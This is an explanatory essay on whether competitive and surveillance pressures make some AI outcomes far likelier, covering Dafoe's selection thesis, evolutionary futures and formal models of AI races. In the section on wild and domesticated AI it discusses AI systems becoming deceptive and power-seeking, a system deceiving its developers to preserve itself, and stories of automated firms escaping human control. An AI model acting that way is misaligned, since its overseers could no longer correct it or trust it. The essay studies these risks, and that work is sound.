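# Whether competition and state surveillance make some AI outcomes far more probable than others

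## What it would mean for pressures to shape outcomes

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, investors fund them, and governments buy, regulate and compete over them. People disagree about how much anyone can choose the outcome. On one view, the incentives acting on companies and states largely determine which systems exist and what they do, so some social outcomes are much more likely than others, whoever is in charge.

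This argument rests mainly on three incentives. Rivalry between firms and between states means that a developer who slows down, for safety or any other reason, may lose ground to one who does not. The search for returns on capital steers money and the research it funds towards the systems that investors expect to earn the most. Government demand for surveillance gives companies a paying customer for tools that identify and track people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. The "prisoner's dilemma" in the headline is a situation in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would prefer that both stop.

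An incentive is a structural pressure if it acts on anyone in a given position, so that replacing the people in that position would change the outcome little. An incidental factor is a cause, such as one leader's choice, without which the outcome would have been different, even with the same incentives.

Four outcomes are at issue: hasty development that raises the risk of catastrophe, the replacement of workers, pervasive surveillance, and a lasting concentration of power. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, covered all four in *AI Governance* (2020). He warned of developers who "cut corners" in a race, of authoritarian surveillance, and of a permanent lock-in of bad values, where lock-in means a condition that is very hard to reverse even if most people want to. He also gave a reason for treating the four together, which is that intense competition gives decision-makers a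 motive to sacrifice any human value that makes them less competitive, including safety, privacy and relative equality.

### Three forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that physical limits and economic incentives allow only one outcome, and people can only change how soon it arrives. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, took roughly this position in the essay "The future of AI is already written", and Drago replied in *Technocalvinism*. The position is a form of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The strong claim is hard to test because its defenders can describe any successful refusal of a technology as a delay.

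In the moderate form, the pressures make some outcomes much more likely than others, but not certain, and anyone who wants a different outcome has to work against the pressures or change them. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money", and regulation changes which uses are profitable. Someone who holds this view can expect a law or treaty to have some effect, which a consistent believer in the strong form cannot.

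The denial treats the pressures as one influence among many. It comes naturally to social constructivists, who hold that people's choices, interests and ideas decide what a technology becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues along these lines that determinism understates how institutions, interests and meanings help to set a technology's course. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how AI executives, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, write about the future. It argues that they present decisions made by particular firms and investors as a historical logic that nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose. This is a good argument against the strong form but a much weaker one against the moderate form, because the paper itself counts "specific incentive structures" among the things that governed those decisions. Even if a decision was contingent, most people in the same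 position could still have made it.

Evidence about AI systems alone will not settle whether competition and state surveillance make some outcomes far more probable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied disputes over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, would transform society. They concluded that the two camps disagree mostly about the history of technological change and only secondarily about the machines. They also noticed that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. Part of the pressure therefore consists of expectations, which can change even if the technology and the market do not.

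### Telling a pressure from an incidental factor

Calling a pressure structural is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and it requires two comparisons. The first is how much less likely the outcome would be if the same people were not under the pressure. The second is how much the likelihood would change if different people were under the same pressure.

Suppose an AI company with close rivals has a 75 percent chance of releasing a powerful model before it has finished testing it. Without the rivals, the chance would be 30 percent under the same executives. With the rivals but different executives, it would be 70 percent. Removing the rivalry lowers the chance by 45 points and replacing the executives lowers it by 5, so the rivalry is a structural pressure and the choice of executives hardly matters. If instead removing the rivals lowered the chance only to 70 percent, and replacing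 the executives lowered it to 30 percent, the hasty release would be mainly due to an incidental factor. A campaign against racing would then not address the main cause.

| Invented case | Rivalry, present executives | No rivalry, same executives | Rivalry, other executives | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | 75% | 30% | 70% | Rivalry |
| Sizes swapped | 75% | 70% | 30% | The executives |

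Even with the original sizes, a quarter of the companies under full pressure would hold back. That fits the moderate form of the claim, but the strong form needs close to 100 percent to release hastily, whoever their executives are. Without rivalry, 30 percent would still release hastily. If rivalry never prevents a hasty release that would have happened anyway, then it causes 45 of every 75 hasty releases that occur under it, and the other 30 would have happened regardless. Attributing any single hasty release to rivalry would therefore be right 60 percent of the time.

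The choice of replacements can easily bias the comparison. Replacing one ambitious founder with another will barely change the result, which proves very little. A fair test covers the range of people who could plausibly hold the position. But the pressure may itself narrow that range, if boards dismiss cautious executives or cautious companies fail. The same idea applied to whole societies is Dafoe's thesis that military and economic competition weeds out ways of living that forgo useful technology. People and pressures can also both have large effects, in which case it is a mistake to look for one main cause.

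Nobody can rerun history with different people, so most claims of this kind rest on argument. For example, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, held that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed, according to Quartz (2026). This implies that different people in the same position would change the outcome little. That may well be correct, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in not pausing alone, and Karpf points out that it was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Laboratory games can separate the effects of position and person more cleanly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option than those who were ahead, in an analysis that controlled for their taste for risk.

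An argument that a pressure shapes outcomes needs evidence of the pressure's direction as well as its size. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competitors who each act rationally may not produce the best safety for all, but that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes competition encouraging responsible practices. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies became much more interested in the practice. The anecdote comes from an interested party, but it is plausible enough that companies competing for staff will copy what staff want.

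### Whether, when, in what form, and under whose control

People arguing about whether a technology is inevitable often treat four questions as one: whether anyone builds it, when, what form it takes, and who controls its use. Pressures may determine the answer to one of these questions and leave another largely undecided.

Amodei's statements show that whether AI advances is a separate question from when and in what form. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called the progress of the underlying technology "inexorable" but thought it entirely possible to change the order in which people build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. Two months later Amodei still considered a stop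 "both infeasible and undesirable", so only the timing had become negotiable. Karpf replied to the September essay with a question about control, asking why the industry should set the pace, granted that somebody should.

When people confuse whether a technology can be prevented with whether it can be shaped, they concede more than they need to. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the United States Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal thought a pause was unachievable, and according to the paper, the same logic led him to expect no law that would slow or meaningfully shape the technology. That conclusion does not follow, because law may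 still affect when a technology arrives and what form it takes, even if no one can prevent it.

The essay from Mechanize is mainly about what form AI should take, whether agents that automate entire jobs or tools that help people do them. Drago replies that differential technological development, which means deliberately working on some technologies ahead of others, is achievable. The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because both sides could agree that very capable AI is coming and still differ completely over what it will do to workers.

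Perhaps the best historical illustration of control comes from atomic weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and the physicist Leo Szilard saw early on that they would create a need for global control. But when governments tried to arrange such control in 1945 and 1946, Dafoe recounts, much depended on particular people. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly defeated it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Individuals therefore mattered even under the very strong structural pressure of American and Soviet rivalry, though we can't tell from this episode whether better advocacy would have brought agreement.

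### Accident, misuse and structure

Most early discussion of AI's dangers divided them into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one agent whose better behaviour would have prevented it. They proposed a third perspective, structure, for situations in which the level of risk would "basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

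AI can change the situations in which people make decisions, and existing incentives affect how people build and use AI. If better data processing let one state find another's hidden nuclear forces, the second state might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, and war could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the effect of incentives with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

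Later classifications keep the idea of structural risk but define its boundaries differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risks as harms from interactions among many agents where "no single agent is at fault". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put labour market effects in the last category. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also have a systemic category, but they treat race dynamics separately, as an amplifier of every kind of risk. Their arrangement suits the Uber case, an accident with a commercial motive behind it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which the researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, similarly treats structure as a way of looking at any risk,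 and concludes that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much of a given risk would go away if the incentives changed.

The main objection is that structural risk is only a sum of individual decisions. If a car's brakes were switched off, an engineer did it and could have refused, whatever the incentives. The best answer, in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), accepts this premise. Critch tells several versions of a story in which automated companies gradually escape human control. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate to avoid falling behind, but competition to produce leads to the same outcome in each. One can attribute that outcome to the combined behaviour of many agents or to competitive pressure,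 and Critch compares the two accounts to chemical and biological descriptions of the same human body.

Explaining outcomes by pressures is useful because it predicts what stays the same when the individuals change. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on, and the straggler soon catches up. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. Similarly, a limit that binds every competitor at once may succeed where an appeal to one company fails.

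The objection refutes the view that structure is an extra actor behind the real ones, but not the claim that different actors under the same pressures would have produced the same outcome. It rightly puts the burden of proof on those who make that claim. Critch's stories are fiction, and they assume that the outcome would stay the same if the actors changed, which is the point they illustrate. In the Uber case, Zwetsloot and Dafoe infer the pressure from the engineers' reported fears. Nobody has shown that another team in the same unit would have disabled the brake.

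In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) complained that the word "accident" lets developers off too lightly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "structural" sounds even more forgiving, as though no one in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed about the rhetoric but thought "structural" was often the more accurate word, because without it people conclude that developers need only be more careful. DeepMind's phrase about fault invites Shah's reading, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns only whether the risk would have changed, so an engineer can be both culpable and replaceable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes that combination across the industry: without outside constraints, the actors whom the experts judged most responsible for addressing the risks have structural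 reasons not to act.

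## How competition selects technologies and ways of living

In the cases that interest Dafoe, people who resist competitive pressure lose territory or customers to people who do not, until hardly anyone lives the old way. He calls this thesis military-economic adaptationism. He published it in 2015, in *On Technological Determinism*, and defended it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. By then he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

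### The mechanism

When a technology becomes available, most groups may ignore or ban it, but one adopts it and gains wealth or military force. That group then puts pressure on its neighbours through trade or war, and they must either adopt the technology too or lose resources to those who have. After enough rounds, nearly everyone uses it, including people who would have preferred that nobody did. Responding to the older argument against determinism that technology merely opens a door, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

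Competition usually selects more than a single device. Dafoe uses the term ways of living for technologies together with the social arrangements around them. A country that wants modern artillery also needs steelworks, engineers and a treasury that can pay for both, so it may have to change its schools and taxes to keep up. However, other groups can go on as before if the technology gives little advantage or an ocean keeps the adopter away.

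Dafoe pictures selection as a set of layers, with environmental limits at the top, then military and economic competition, then culture, then individual psychology. Anyone can make the first piece of a new kind of art, but the art spreads only if other people like it enough to copy it and someone pays for it. The society that pays must withstand economic competition and, sooner or later, a hostile neighbour. Even a society that withstands both can fail if it ruins the land that feeds it. Each layer leaves a range of possibilities open to the layers below, and that range can be wide. For example, societies with many different kinds of music can win wars.

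People also anticipate selection. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash aeroplanes to find out which wings work. Governments and firms similarly work out what a rival could do to them, and change before the rival does it.

Anticipation makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If a country modernises its army and nobody attacks, it may have acted from fear of attack or from an ideology of national greatness, and Dafoe concedes that either description can fit the same behaviour. One partial test is whether countries adopt technology faster when rivalry intensifies, and *Technological Change and the International System* reports that they did over two centuries.

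Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely does not design its cities out of fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, although warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics. This is a substantial concession, because it makes the thesis much less likely to explain states' housing policy, even if it may explain why they want missiles.

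### Choice up close, constraint from a distance

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner treated technology almost as a force with a will of its own. The social constructivists who came after them replied that people who study an invention closely find no such force, only people with rival ideas and many dead ends. They argued that even the bicycle could have ended up with a different design.

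Dafoe noticed that scholars who studied daily decisions tended to find choice, while those who studied centuries tended to find constraint. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some study how wind makes ripples, others study the waves from thrown stones, and an eccentric insists that the water rises when the moon is overhead. The first two groups can explain everything they see on the surface. The eccentric is right about the tides but has no mechanism to explain them. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the missing mechanism for long-run constraint in history.

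Both kinds of scholar can be right at their own scale. Suppose a society has a 1 percent chance each year of a war that does serious harm to societies with backward technology. A historian who studies a single decade will find no such war about 90 percent of the time and will reasonably explain events by the people involved, while one who studies three centuries will find at least one such war about 95 percent of the time.

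Most decisions about AI fall between these scales, and the theory doesn't specify which one applies. Dafoe explained his move to DeepMind by saying that in pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of key individuals. This is consistent with his thesis if competition filters outcomes over generations but much still depends on individuals over months or years.

Some long trends look too steady to be the sum of individual decisions. Dafoe mentions the predictable growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and how quickly German and Japanese output returned to its earlier path after the Second World War. He also thinks that breakthroughs in AI have a natural window of time. Researchers understood how to train neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make the method practical, and once it was cheap, any doctoral student could have tried it. But none of this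 shows that competition is the cause, since cheap computing could explain the window without any rivalry. Dafoe accepts that such trends are not sufficient evidence, so he looked for a society that had rejected a useful technology.

### Japan's guns and Britain's power stations

He found it in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1868. He told 80,000 Hours that Japan had firearms and cannon at the start of the period, but that the shogunate then gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had "lost the technology". This way of life lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders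 set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

The claim that Japan gave up the gun is famous in English largely because of *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Most English-language accounts rely heavily on it, according to Enomoto, who reviewed writing on Japanese gun control. Perrin thought that Japanese firearms were arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, and that the Japanese turned away from them after 1637. Kirkus Reviews at the time called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

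The historian David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows, by contrast, that guns were surprisingly common in villages around Edo, now Tokyo. For much of the Tokugawa period, villagers regarded guns as farm tools. They used them to scare or kill animals that damaged crops, and did not use them in fights with each other. Guns became unmistakably weapons only from the 1840s, amid anxiety about masterless samurai and other wanderers.

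The regulations fit Howell's picture better than Perrin's. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi's "sword hunts" of the 1580s and 1590s targeted peasants' swords and left them their guns, according to the history wiki Samurai Archives, which summarises Howell. Rules on peasants' weapons began only in 1657, with exceptions for hunters and for farmers troubled by wild boar. Gunsmiths still made handguns and small cannon when the shogunate asked for them. Samurai Archives also records that the shogunate counted the guns in circulation and confiscated many. But Japan never lost the technology or came close to being free of guns.

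This correction weakens the case as an example of a society deliberately uninventing something useful, but it weakens Dafoe's thesis much less and may even support it. The shogunate had ended the wars between Japan's lords, and the sea kept foreign armies away, so for two centuries there was very little competition to select for better guns. Japanese weapons fell behind mainly because nobody was fighting. Wiblin pointed out that a people on the Asian steppe would never have had the freedom to let their weapons fall behind. The pressure returned when steamships made the sea less of a barrier. Perry's arrival largely settled that Japan would change and roughly when, but Japanese factions fought for fifteen years over what form the change would take.

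It is still only one case, and Dafoe chose it because it was so clear. He says most cases are messier, because societies also imitate the rich and powerful ones they admire.

Dafoe's second case concerns electricity. The historian Thomas Hughes described how Britain began with local power stations under local control, an arrangement that Hughes thought suited British ideas of democracy. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this lasted until the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and Britain adopted more of a national grid, but that date is wrong. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid, which was carrying power before the war began. The case therefore shows economic pressure working through ordinary legislation, without a military threat. It also shows that the pressure can be selective. The grid displaced many small power stations because they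 were expensive, but local councils and companies went on distributing electricity until nationalisation in 1948.

If competition tends to remove arrangements that put their adopters at a disadvantage, people who want to steer technology need alternatives that can survive competition. Dafoe thinks it is important to develop protective technologies early, and notes that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. But he doubts that this is often feasible. Someone has to identify two workable paths before market competitors do, and predict where each will lead, including the further inventions it makes possible.

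### How much a Darwinian explanation explains

In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg is troubled that people can tell a story about selection for almost any practice that has survived. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every social practice of interest is an adaptation, but doubts that this helps explain any particular practice.

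A biologist studying an animal's behaviour can consider a short list of pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators. The list for human societies is nearly endless, and its items contradict each other. Economic opportunity under capitalism may draw immigrants to the United States, while a rejection of capitalist modernity draws recruits to Islamic State. Researchers can rarely settle such questions by experiment, because they cannot assign religions or social norms at random. When the evidence does support an adaptive explanation, historians usually knew it already. For example, they recognised without evolutionary theory that irrigation helped the Sumerians outgrow their neighbours.

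Bagg's criticism weakens broad theories of cultural evolution more than it weakens Dafoe's. Bagg accepts that better farming and better weapons spread because they gave their users an advantage, and that recurring arms races fit the Darwinian pattern. Dafoe's thesis names these pressures in advance, so its defenders can't pick whichever pressure fits the result. But Bagg adds that these pressures may not matter much compared with others, especially in the modern era. Dafoe's concession to Wiblin supports the same conclusion. To explain a recent event by competition, one needs evidence not only that a technology spread, but that somebody gained resources or force from it and that others adopted it for that reason.

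### Futures that nobody chooses

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses farming to show how large an unchosen change can be. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the destruction of the older way of life. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it. Assadi presents this account of the archaeology as a plausible interpretation, and the argument depends only on something like it being possible.

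Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition between actors produces it and almost no one would have chosen it. He compares it with the course the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they could. Compromises that leave everybody a little dissatisfied do not count, nor does competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. A possible example is a future with digital minds, meaning software with the mental abilities of a person. If such minds could copy and modify themselves, those that worked hardest might multiply, and traits that did not help them compete might disappear. In an extreme version, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness gives them no economic advantage.

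An evolutionary future could still be good. Dafoe uses the term value erosion for the bad version, in which people sacrifice what they care about to stay competitive. Assadi argues that what spreads and what is good are different properties, so it would be strange if they always went together. Assadi leaves open how bad the result would be.

The modern world is an obvious counterexample. Countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, constitutions last for centuries, and little of this looks like the result of competitive selection. Assadi replies that present conditions may be unusual. Incomes are far above subsistence, so people can afford inefficient choices. Technology also changes too quickly for selection to eliminate the institutions poorly suited to one period before the next begins. If growth and invention eventually slowed, selection could catch up. This reply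 is reasonable but speculative, and it means Assadi's argument applies mainly to the very long run.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could forbid advantageous but unwanted practices. Present international bodies are much weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power but cannot use force. A world government might instead come about by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar acceleration beginning in a country that already had 15 percent could leave it dominant.

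Strong coordination without a central authority is another possibility. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and drawing lots for numbered fishing spots, then moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States find this harder, partly because they cannot easily commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and so consider dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40. The division would make the first country stronger and able to demand more later, so the second has reason not to sign.

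Technology might help countries verify agreements, but it might also help them cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but passed fake warheads as real. The winning program approved objects that contained very little fissile material.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors and keep its way of life. The sea gave the Andaman Islanders this advantage until outsiders could reach them by ship. The sea also protected Tokugawa Japan, and its government was strong enough to stop its lords from fighting each other.

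These conditions yield a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Suppose someone puts the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. Their product is 0.336, so the probability that all three conditions are absent is about 34 percent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when they are all absent, as Assadi assumes, its probability is at least 34 percent. It could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition, or might collapse. But if an evolutionary future were only 75 percent likely in the absence of all three conditions, that route would contribute about 25 percent, and 34 percent would no longer be a lower bound. Assadi also scales the result down for the chance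 that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, so a 10 percent chance of that would reduce 34 percent to about 30.

Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future. The arithmetic alone does not quite show this, because a person who considers each condition only 63 percent likely to appear, if the earlier ones have not, gets a lower bound of about 5 percent. But the probability of an evolutionary future could be much higher than its lower bound. To dismiss it, that person must also believe that people would use the government, the agreements or the defences to choose well, and would keep doing so. Assadi's conclusion is right once one includes this second belief.

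### Wild and domesticated AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out this argument in detail before rejecting it. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the difference. AI systems appear to meet these conditions, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers carry successful features over into later models. In nature, selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, which "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking,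 and follow weak moral constraints".

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and many breeds are meek and obedient because aggressive dogs left few offspring. Lewontin's conditions don't specify whether a blind process or a person does the selecting, but the outcome depends on which it is, so Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if selection is blind. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because developers borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign their own in large leaps.

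Market competition can reward safety, and it does not make selection blind. Airlines compete for passengers who care about crashes, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich add that whether competition rewards safety depends on customers' preferences, regulation and liability. They also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its designers understand its workings so poorly.

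One objection is that an intelligent system might work out which traits its developers were selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which deceives its developers to preserve itself must already be selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair point against Hendrycks's evolutionary story, but a deceptive system would be dangerous whatever had made it deceptive. Boudry and Friederich also accept part of Hendrycks's argument, that selection could favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision, as domestic animals do when they go feral.

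Their example of a system under human control was GPT-4, which did not produce its own successor. That contrast is less sharp now that, as Amodei observed, AI is speeding up the development of its successors. The comparison with domestication still applies as long as people choose which systems to keep and release, but it becomes less reassuring if they delegate more of the testing that informs their choice.

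Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication does not guarantee safety either, because people breed attack dogs and armed forces may select AI systems for lethality. The result depends on what the breeders want, and AI's breeders are themselves competing. If an airline cuts corners and a plane crashes, its passengers will blame it. An AI developer that cuts corners may add a little to a risk that falls mostly on other people, and its customers would then have much less reason to punish it.

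## How races between AI companies trade safety for speed

In an AI race, developers gain by finishing before their rivals, and may give up safety to do so. Researchers have studied such races with mathematical models and, more recently, with experiments in which people or language models play AI companies. The mathematical models clarify which assumptions lead to the conclusion that companies will trade safety for speed, but they cannot show that real companies do. That conclusion depends heavily on whether a company that holds back escapes the harm its rivals may cause.

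### Safety as the price of winning

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

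A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

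Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and their enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the enmity, 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The leader's score, which is its capability minus its safety level, is then 0.3. The rival can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30 percent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also comes to 0.3, so it has no reason to cut. But if the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and that is worth more than the 0.4 it would get by losing. The leader therefore can't be that careful without giving the rival a reason to cut safety. If the enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the chance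 of disaster would be 70 percent.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, partly because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. The effect of information is more surprising. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
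| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to cut safety if it knows that it is weak or that it leads a close rival. More teams generally mean more risk, but extra teams can lower it if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the best of many teams is unlikely to be a weak one that takes risks.

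### How many competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger share of its own on speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

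They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would suffer just as much from a catastrophe as one that stays in, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A limit that binds every competitor would let them stop racing, which they would prefer.

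*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the paper, a greater risk of catastrophe makes this region larger instead of deterring competitors.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms.

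Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of catastrophe for everyone. All players end up equally reckless, because a player who is more careful than the rest loses ground without reducing the danger. How reckless they are depends on the player who values winning most.

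Two competitors are the worst case in this model if winning is worth little compared with surviving. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. A single developer would still be safer than two. Adding a first rival reduces safety in all the models, but the effect of a third or fourth differs between them, so merging five companies into two might not improve safety.

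### A race measured in months

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to quantify the trade-off between safety and speed. Gan models three companies going through a "takeoff period" at the same time. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so a company chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it chooses. Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

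The danger at any moment follows this equation:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here F is the AI's capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. h(F) is the danger of having an AI that capable, and it accumulates every month. k(F) is the danger of training a stronger AI with unknown properties, so it increases with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

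Slowing down therefore means that a company knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends longer at each level, which adds danger. The case for slowing down depends on how much researchers learn about safety in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only add danger, and in Gan's calibration companies would not slow down even if they acted together.

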